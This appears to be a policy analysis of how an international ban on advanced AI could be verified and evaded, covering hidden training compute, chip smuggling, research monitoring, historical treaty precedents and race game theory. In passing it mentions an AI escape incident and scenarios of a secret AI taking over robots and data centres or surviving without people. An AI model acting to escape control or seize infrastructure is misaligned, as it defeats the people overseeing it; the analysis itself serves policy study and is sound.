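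Satellite imagery can help monitor the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match what had been built. Analysts can see large halls, electrical substations, cooling equipment and rows of backup generators, but not the chips. The method suits sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts, whereas 10,000 H100 chips draw only about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues still expect a site with more than 10,000 H100s to be visible from above because of its large footprint, electrical substation and heat. They would combine the images with electricity data, sales records, and information from informers and spies.

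If these sources pointed to a suspicious building, the treaty would allow a challenge inspection. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. This is a serious flaw, although a refusal would make the other side suspicious.

### Watching research

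The treaty's restrictions on research need checking too. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. All of this is possible now, though it would give officials considerable power over scientists.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical. If many of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. Governments could also give these people other work, just as an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research from 1994.

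Monitoring researchers is probably the weakest of the checks, since an idea doesn't require a factory or power supply. Baker and colleagues warn that the success of interviews and whistleblowing depends on how loyal the cheats are to each other and how well they lie. A small team looking for a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less.

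### How long a secret training run would take

The treaty's own numbers show what an undeclared cluster could do. Scher and colleagues assume that a chip works at half its top speed with low-precision arithmetic. An H100 then performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 16 of them, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored, perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time needed to reach the forbidden training total of 10²⁴ FLOP is

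10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

The table applies the same speed per chip to larger clusters, which would be illegal outside declared sites.

| H100 chips | 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of an existing model) | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for a new model) | 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred times that limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
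| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Someone with a legal cluster could break the limit on further training in 73 days, which makes that limit much less secure than the one on new models. A hidden site with 100 chips, which inspectors could easily miss, would reach the limit for new models in four months. On its own this would not be very dangerous, because the resulting model would have been trained with less computation than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

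Better methods would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips two years today would take the same chips 27 days three years from now. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of sixty a year, at which the same work would take 12 days after one year. The limits on chips therefore depend heavily on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to check.

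### What happens when someone cheats

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council could then order more monitoring or make the country give up chips. Members that went on to sabotage or attack the project would have to state publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass the limit for new models in 28 hours, well before the deadline for an explanation. It would need four months to reach a hundred times the limit, which leaves time to respond if someone notices early. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that if inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

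Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for enforcement, but Iran was much weaker than its attackers. If the United States or China broke the treaty, anyone who attacked its data centres would risk nuclear war. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be willing to enforce the rules on others. That is much less plausible when the violator is a superpower than when it is a small state.

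### Whether governments are losing the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later. He sorts them into four groups and judges how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring |
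| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that improve when run for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Public dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

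The five almost irreversible developments all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Barnett also thinks nobody can tell when a point of no return is near. He recommends starting early with cheaper measures, such as tracking chips and keeping chipmaking concentrated, which would help even a government that never imposed a ban.

Harack and colleagues sound more hopeful, finding that states could verify many AI agreements today. These include agreements to share knowledge about risks, share chips and pool resources, but most are not bans. A ban would need rules about what data centres compute, and they conclude that states could not verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss.

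The two works disagree less than they seem to, and Scher, the treaty's first author, also contributed to the Oxford report. Harack and colleagues mainly ask whether engineers can build the monitoring, while Barnett asks what will have changed by the time they finish. If computing needs fall threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 41 in five years. Governments could then monitor large data centres very well and still miss dangerous projects running on a few dozen chips elsewhere.

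Baker and colleagues think preventing violations indefinitely is probably unworkable, so they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues want a ban that could last decades, which would require the research restrictions to work for that long.

### How much doubt is tolerable

No system of checks will catch every violation, so governments must decide how much uncertainty to accept. They faced the same question when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

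Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the dispute over how many inspections a test ban should allow each year. American officials first wanted 20, later treated eight to ten as enough, and by 1963 were asking for seven. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed. No measurement could have settled the question, and Daley describes both sides' final numbers as political judgements.

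Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a compromise in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. He noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections anywhere in the country over five years, plus ten in one of those areas, the Kuril Islands. The plan averaged three countrywide inspections a year, as Khrushchev wanted, but allowed up to seven in a single year.

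The talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed anyway. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. The treaty ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere but let them keep developing weapons through underground tests. AI negotiators could make a similar bargain by exempting small clusters, as the MIRI treaty does. The risk is that dangerous work would move to those clusters.

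Khrushchev also had a reason to keep inspectors out that was unrelated to cheating. He later wrote that they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". Daley expects the same problem with AI, because data centre inspections could reveal military work or how quickly a country can expand its computing power. If the country then limits access, its rival becomes less certain of its compliance and demands more access, which makes the country more worried about spying. Better technology might not break this cycle, since the AI that checks inspection data for signs of cheating could also extract secrets from it.

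Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, compared the risk of a treaty with the risk of having none, and thought the United States would be worse off without one. Comparing these risks is a better test than asking whether anyone could ever cheat. It does not settle the question for AI, because governments disagree about how dangerous unrestricted development would be.

### Checking an exemption for narrow AI

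Most narrow systems would add nothing to the inspectors' work, because they fall below the treaty's threshold for approval. Allowing large ones would make inspection harder, because inspectors would have to find out what each large training run was for. If all large runs were illegal, they would only have to establish that none was happening.

Suppose a weather service gets permission to train a model above the main limit. Baker and colleagues distinguish a false declaration from an honest one that breaks the rules, and inspectors would have to guard against both. Inspectors would repeat part of the training to confirm that the chips ran the declared program, and examine the data to make sure it contained atmospheric measurements and not a large collection of text. They would then test the finished model for other abilities and check that nobody trained it further on something else.

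Verification would be harder for biology than for weather, because forbidden data can look much like permitted data. Inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise dangerous genetic sequences among millions of harmless ones. Daley similarly contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

The exemption therefore relies on monitoring methods that are still prototypes. If inspectors do not trust those methods and keep the chips switched off, permitted projects stop along with forbidden ones. Governments could reduce the problem by giving large narrow projects their own buildings, chips and resident inspectors. Until the monitoring improves, a simpler choice would be to allow narrow AI only below the general limits on computation. That would permit systems the size of AlphaFold but not the largest weather models.

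## Estimating how much development would go underground

Opponents of a ban on AI often say that it would drive development into hiding, where nobody could supervise it. Some work would almost certainly continue. The danger would depend on how many projects continued, who ran them, how careful they were compared with the legal projects they replaced, and how capable their systems became.

A ban can reduce the total risk even if each secret project is more dangerous than a legal one. Suppose 20 companies are building advanced AI openly, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Suppose a ban closes all 20 but leaves two secret projects, each five times as dangerous, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With four secret projects, it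 would be about 34%, slightly higher than without a ban.

The numbers are invented, but a critic of a ban has to show both that secret developers would be reckless and that enough of them would have the computing power to build what the ban forbids. No major power has banned advanced AI, so the evidence comes from bans on other things and from today's controls on chips and models.

### What happened after three earlier bans

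The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories set up after the signing that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other.

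Secrecy also made the work more dangerous for people nearby. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. American intelligence suspected a leak within a year, but Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

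This is the most worrying precedent for a treaty between the United States and China, because a superpower cheated for almost two decades behind a civilian front. A government could disguise AI research in the same way, but it would have more trouble hiding the chips and power supply that a large training run needs. The draft AI treaties also include the inspections that the 1972 convention lacked.

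China's ban on bitcoin mining covered equipment much more like that used for AI. Bitcoin miners compete for rewards by solving numerical puzzles on warehouses of specialised chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021. The government began closing mines in May, and by July the centre's estimate for China was zero. By September it had risen to 22%. The centre works out locations from miners' internet addresses, and it concluded that many miners had probably kept operating in secret and then become less careful about hiding their locations. Reuters reported in November 2025 that an industry index put China's share at about 14%.

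The ban therefore removed at least half of China's share, but it did not reduce mining worldwide for long. Global mining power fell by about half between May and July 2021 and recovered by the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. A national ban on AI data centres could have the same result.

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than AI training, however. A miner can scatter machines across a hundred sheds because the machines hardly need to communicate. Most training in 2025 needed fast connections between chips, so a secret developer who scattered chips this way would train models much more slowly.

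The record for CFC-11 is more encouraging. Manufacturers used this gas to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone layer, so governments agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The last countries had to stop making it by 2010. Emissions fell from more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012, and most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and equipment.

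In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitute. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes a year. At its worst, the increase was around 4% of the old peak in emissions, but illegal production was larger than the increase in emissions because foam holds the gas for years.

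Cheating on the CFC-11 ban had little chance of staying hidden, since anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, yet scientists still took more than five years to report it. A training run releases no gas that scientists on another continent can measure.

### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best current evidence of how well governments can control this hardware. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

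Epoch AI's estimate begins with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI discounts the total because some claims may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

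Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The guess is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Uncertainty about this number accounts for much of the wide range in the final estimate.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' side by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two methods rely on some of the same press reports.

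Later evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. That is a tiny number, but it includes only purchases that appeared in official records.

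The trade has continued despite the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that American officials announced over 12 months, Fortune (2026) reported. One company paid $252 million of that for shipping chipmaking machines, which leaves less than $170 million for all other cases. The largest smuggling case alone allegedly involves $2.5 billion of servers.

Smuggling also grew as the rules tightened. Epoch AI's central estimates rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to new restrictions that made smuggling more profitable. A ban that made chips scarcer would probably also raise their black-market price.

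These figures are a poor guide to how many chips would escape under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have to deceive only one of the two governments. Nvidia also still makes huge numbers of chips for legal customers, and smugglers can divert some of them. A treaty that both governments enforced, with inspectors at the factories, would remove most of those advantages.

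It would not remove the chips already in the country. The central estimate is 660,000 chips, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000. Each cluster could exceed the MIRI treaty's limit for new models in 28 hours. The chips now belong to many buyers, and a secret project would have to gather them without attracting attention.

### Resold access to restricted models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their leading models in mainland China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarizes a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, explains that developers there can still use them through resellers. The resellers pass requests through accounts that look legitimate, and some charge as little as 10% of the normal price for Claude. They keep prices low by pooling discounts and free credits or, in some cases, using stolen credit cards. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial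 evidence, so the size of the market is unclear.

Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. Researchers at CISPA, a German security laboratory, tested a resold service labelled "Gemini-2.5" and found that it answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, while the real model scored almost 84%. Resellers also record customers' requests and sell them. A doctor using such a service could therefore get worse advice than the legal product would give and expose patients' information.

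This is underground use, which a ban on development would not necessarily affect. Use can turn into development through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the new models lacked the necessary safeguards. It has a commercial interest in the complaint, and some critics called the company hypocritical because AI companies train on other people's copyrighted work.

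Resellers depend on a legal model running somewhere else. If only one country banned advanced AI, its citizens could buy access to foreign models through similar resellers. But if every major country enforced a capability ban, resellers would have no stronger model to sell. Distillation would then mainly spread existing abilities to more people, because imitating a model is a poor way to surpass it.

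### How much computing power a state could hide

The most detailed estimate of a future secret programme comes from AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It accompanies *AI 2040*, the group's scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. The group estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, and sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

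The estimate assumes that China begins one year before the deal and plans the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out the group's recommended policies competently. It counts only what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A longer head start or careless enforcement would raise the figure.

Even a small percentage of the world's AI chips can be dangerous. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s. In one branch, the hidden project has about 500,000. It could reach Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume.

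Half a million H100s would be hard to hide in one place. They draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, several times the power draw at which analysts can spot a site from space. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, but a secret project would probably still have to spread its chips across many buildings, which would slow training.

A hidden project would also do research more slowly. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of questions the group has not settled, gives a best guess that cutting computing power to a tenth would make rapid AI self-improvement six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would move about ten times more slowly than a legal company with 10 million.

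That comparison helps only while legal developers keep making progress. Under a complete halt, a slow secret project would eventually overtake everyone. In the online discussion of its *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project gave this as a reason for doubting a plan to dismantle the chip industry. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage if legal AI were widespread, but it might give a large one if the world had given up AI.

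A critic in the same discussion replied that a halt would also leave a secret AI with few robots and data centres to take over. Its owners would have to build their own, and other countries would see the construction. The critic put the chance of spies discovering the project at over 70% and pointed out that chips mostly fail after about five years, so a project with no new supply would shrink. The critic also thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their chip factories would be too frightened to cheat. Another participant disagreed, arguing that each government could still gain power by building slightly better AI than its rival.

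The disagreement over motives is the hardest to settle. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded their programme anyway, but they wanted the weapons and did not expect to lose control of them. A government that believed superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens would have less reason to cheat than they did, though one that only claimed to believe this to get a treaty would still have plenty of reason.

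Larsen says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The group has not settled how to tell early whether developers can prevent the theft of a model's weights. A hidden project that stole the weights would skip the expensive training, so an estimate based on chips could badly understate what it could do.

### What happens when algorithms improve

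If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time for it to fall by a factor of *k* is

*t* = log(*k*) ÷ log(*r*).

Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. A project would be much easier to hide if the number of chips it needed fell a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 100. This would take log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years, if the number fell threefold each year, and about 1.1 years if it fell sixtyfold.

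Restrictions on research would lengthen these times. If a ban halved the speed of progress, the hundredfold fall would take twice as long.

| Yearly fall in computation needed without a ban | Normal speed | Half speed | One-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |

The same calculation shows how much the critic's point about worn-out chips depends on research. Suppose a hidden project loses 90% of its chips over five years. If research tripled what each chip could do every year, each remaining chip would do the work of 243 chips at the start, and the project would be 24 times as powerful as when it began. If research limits cut progress to a tenth of its normal speed, each remaining chip would do the work of only 1.7 chips at the start, and the project would have about a sixth of its original power.

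Progress would probably slow even without such limits, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is roughly right, many improvements would be little use to someone with 100 chips, and the table's left-hand column is too pessimistic. But nobody knows whether a completely different method might work on modest hardware.

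People who want to slow hidden projects disagree about whether to publish research. AI Futures Project wants legal developers to share all of theirs, partly because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals get for free. The group would let AI improve mainly through more chips, which hidden projects cannot copy. One critic objected that researchers have made most advances by sharing ideas freely, so governments should punish people who spread those ideas.

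Secrecy also carries a risk. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's research in secret, both governments would learn any extremely efficient method that researchers found. Either could then use it covertly on a small number of chips. Publication would give the method to everyone else too, including criminals. A ban works best if nobody finds the method, which is why the MIRI treaty restricts the research as well as its publication.

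### Models that people already have

A hidden developer can start with a downloaded open-weight model and improve it using far less computation than its original training required. Underground work would therefore start from roughly the best open-weight model available when the ban begins. A ban that prevented new releases would stop that starting point from improving, but it rises with each year of delay before the ban.

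Better algorithms could also make old models more dangerous. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion worried that public research would produce techniques for strengthening open-weight models that seemed safe when their developers released them. A government could restrict such techniques, but it could not recall the models.

Software has outlasted legal prohibitions before. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that conceals who is sending cryptocurrency, for allegedly helping people launder more than $7 billion. According to Packin and Jabotinsky's *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, the program runs on a public network with no central operator to shut down, and it reportedly processed over $2 million the day after the sanctions. An open-weight model also keeps working after its developer has closed, although its user still needs chips and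 electricity.

Most of these models would pose no new danger unless someone trained them further. That training could be done on a cluster small enough to be legal under the MIRI treaty, which a count of large hidden data centres would not include.

### Who would carry on, and how carefully

A ban would change who develops AI. Governments could search large companies' offices and imprison their directors, so most of these companies would probably stop or move to a country without a ban. The remaining developers would include governments that exempt themselves, small groups with downloaded models, and individuals who do not believe the danger is real. Of these, only a government could plausibly hide hundreds of thousands of chips.

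Secret developers would probably be less careful. They could not invite outside testers or warn others about an accident without exposing themselves, and they would choose staff partly for their willingness to keep quiet. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Secret developers would have strong reasons to conceal such an incident, as Soviet officials concealed the accident at Sverdlovsk.

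Fear of discovery could also make some projects somewhat safer. A developer hiding from foreign intelligence would want to keep its systems off the internet, which would make an escape like OpenAI's less likely. It would also move more slowly because it would have fewer chips. This is only modest reassurance, since a slow, isolated project could still produce a system that nobody can control.

The number of people who break the law would depend heavily on what it forbids. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. The programmers wanted a product that was legal in neighbouring countries and were not trying to build anything dangerous.

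A full ban would turn many people into offenders, along with hospitals and weather services that kept using specialised models. Investigators would have to search for a few dangerous projects among a huge number of harmless violations. A capability ban that allowed narrow AI and existing chatbots would give most people no reason to break it.

Legal alternatives do not completely remove the temptation to develop AI illegally. Some foam makers went back to CFC-11 after it was banned because it saved money, and AGI could be worth vastly more than cheaper foam. But a hospital that can legally train a model to find tumours has little reason to hide its chips, and each honest owner who registers leaves investigators with fewer places to search.

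## Judging the effect on competition between companies and states

A country that obeys a ban has to worry about rivals that never signed it as well as those that cheat. Companies have the same problem with each other. If only the cautious ones stop, someone less cautious may build the dangerous system instead.

### Why a developer that fears catastrophe may still race

Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public leaked in September 2026. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the plans included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

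Developers race partly for money, but a developer may also believe that its rivals are more careless. Suppose a company expects that if it stays out, a rival will build AGI with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and it thinks its own AGI would carry a 10% chance. If it joins the race and the two are equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 15%. But the extra competition may make both hurry. If that adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the average is 20% again, the same as if the company had stayed out.

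Governments can reason in the same way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Before the first atomic bomb test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Germany had already surrendered by then, which probably made it easier to be strict.

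### A two-player race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the choice as a simple game in *Against racing to AGI*. In the version below, two countries each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, and higher numbers mean better results.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 4 each | Country 0, rival 3 |
| **Country races** | Country 3, rival 0 | 1 each |

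If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is at least one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

If a lone racer gets 5, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each.

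A country can therefore race because it fears being left with 0 or because it wants a prize worth more than 4, and trust can remove only the first reason.

Penalties can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *d* and impose a penalty of *F*. The prize of 5 is then worth 5 − *dF* on average, and restraint is the better choice if *p* ≥ 1/(*dF*). If inspectors catch half of all cheats and the penalty is 4, *dF* is 2 and the threshold returns to one half. If they catch only a fifth, *dF* is 0.8 and the threshold is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

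| What changes | Lone racer | Restrained country facing a racer | Both race | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 1 | At least 50% |
| Larger prize | 5 | 0 | 1 | Never high enough |
| Larger prize, but half of cheats lose 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | At least 50% |
| Larger prize, but 90% of cheats lose 4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | At least 28% |
| Early warning gives the restrained country time to respond | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | At least 33% |
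| Both countries think any race is more dangerous | 2 | −1 | 0 | At least 33% |
| Specialised AI protects the restrained country | 3 | 1 | 1 | Anything |

A country can sincerely fear AGI and still race, because a catastrophe would harm it even if it held back. In that row of the table, a country that is sure its rival will race gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back.

Trust is also harder to achieve with more players. If a single racer can spoil the result, a company with five rivals needs all five to hold back. For an even chance of that, each rival must independently be about 87% likely to hold back, since 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5. A national law can solve this problem for companies because it binds all of them at once and a court can punish any that cheat, but countries have no such authority above them.

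### Three policies in the game

**One country bans AGI alone.** The rival sees the ban before it decides what to do. In the original game it gets 4 by following and 3 by racing, so it should follow. If racing alone gets it 5 instead, it races and the banning country gets 0. If the country had raced, the rival would probably have raced too, and each would have got 1. The ban is therefore worth trying if the rival is at least 25% likely to follow. The threshold was 50% in the original game because a country that banned AGI also gave up a chance of winning alone, whereas here it gives up only the 1 from a mutual race.

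The result depends heavily on how bad losing would be. If a rival with AGI could dominate the country permanently, and that outcome is worth −2 instead of 0, the chance has to be at least 50%. Companies and researchers might also move abroad, which would strengthen the rival. A country with few leading developers gives up little by banning AGI, but its example may have little influence on a superpower.

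If both countries agree to a ban, they can get 4 each, and penalties make cheating less attractive. The expected penalty has to be larger than the prize minus 4. This is harder to achieve if the ban works well, because a small covert project could gain a bigger advantage once everyone else has stopped. If the prize rose to 8, a penalty of 4 would not be enough even if inspectors caught every cheat.

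A country could give up general AI but compete hard in specialised AI, building the best drones, chip-design software and drug-discovery models so that a rival with AGI would not leave it helpless. If this raises its result from restraining against a racer from 0 to 1, it does as well by restraining as by racing, even when it has no trust in the rival. It then no longer has to race out of fear, but it would still be tempted to, because a country that could win 5 would prefer to race if there was any chance that the rival would hold back. Specialised AI would therefore work better alongside a joint ban than as a replacement for one.

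### Whether rivalry would make specialised systems more general

The policy of competing only in specialised AI assumes that specialised systems can compete with general ones. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that almost everything people are excited about using AI for is possible with tool AI. He also says that today's military AI is tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of it. But Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so his claim does not show that armies will be content with narrow systems.

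There are already signs that armies will not limit themselves to narrow AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The American targeting system Maven reportedly used Claude. A general model is very useful to a headquarters because it can read all the intelligence reports, maps, intercepted messages and supply records that the headquarters has to combine.

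Competition in research also puts pressure on countries to allow general AI. Anthropic expects leading models to shorten development times in chips, biotechnology and advanced materials. A country that allowed only specialised AI would need separate systems for each field, while a rival could use the same general model in all of them.

The pressure to build more general AI is weaker for weapons, because a drone has to be cheap, quick and reliable but does not need a wide range of abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research suggesting that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On that view, a country's strength would depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, so a country with good factories and specialised software could remain competitive for some time.

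Armies face the same pressure to automate that Gwern described in companies, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an army without AI to be outmatched. An army might begin with one system for supplies and another for targets, then connect both to an automated planner. As with Drexler's services, the result would be close to a general-purpose agent even if every part was narrow. A government that wanted to keep its AI narrow would have to forbid those connections in its own armed forces, where it would be least willing to give up an advantage.

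### Whether anyone can win

Tegmark calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks AGI is different because developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

In the game, this means that if either country races, both suffer a disaster, say −10 each. Restraint is then better if there is any chance that the rival will restrain too. If the rival is certain to race, the country's own choice makes no difference. Tegmark therefore expects the United States and China to restrain their own companies out of self-interest, as they do with unsafe drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to do the same.

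His argument depends on the claim that developers would almost certainly lose control of AGI. One commenter on the essay thought the real disagreement was whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. An official who puts the chance of losing control at 10% and the chance of Chinese domination at 50% would not see the competition as a suicide race, and would also write weak safety standards.

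Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to persuade people who think the race can be won. To the familiar dangers of loss of control, misuse and war, they add a gradual transfer of power to machines and a series of disruptions ending in social collapse. They regard these five dangers as largely independent, and making AI obedient deals directly only with loss of control. If each danger had a 5% chance of occurring, the total risk would be about 23%, and eliminating one would reduce it only to about 19%.

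They also argue that racing undermines safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. The winner also might not gain much, because a rival slightly behind could steal or sabotage the leading model. Domination might therefore require a very large lead.

They express the argument by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. At first, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a lone win 4, a mutual race 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. The dangers of racing lower the value of a mutual race to 1, and doubts about winning lower the value of a lone win to 3. The benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint to 5. The game is then a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also show restraint is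 more than one in three.

After the first two changes, racing is still never worse than restraint. It gives the same result if the rival shows restraint and a better one if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the final change, which concerns how much countries would gain from cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely countries are to cooperate.

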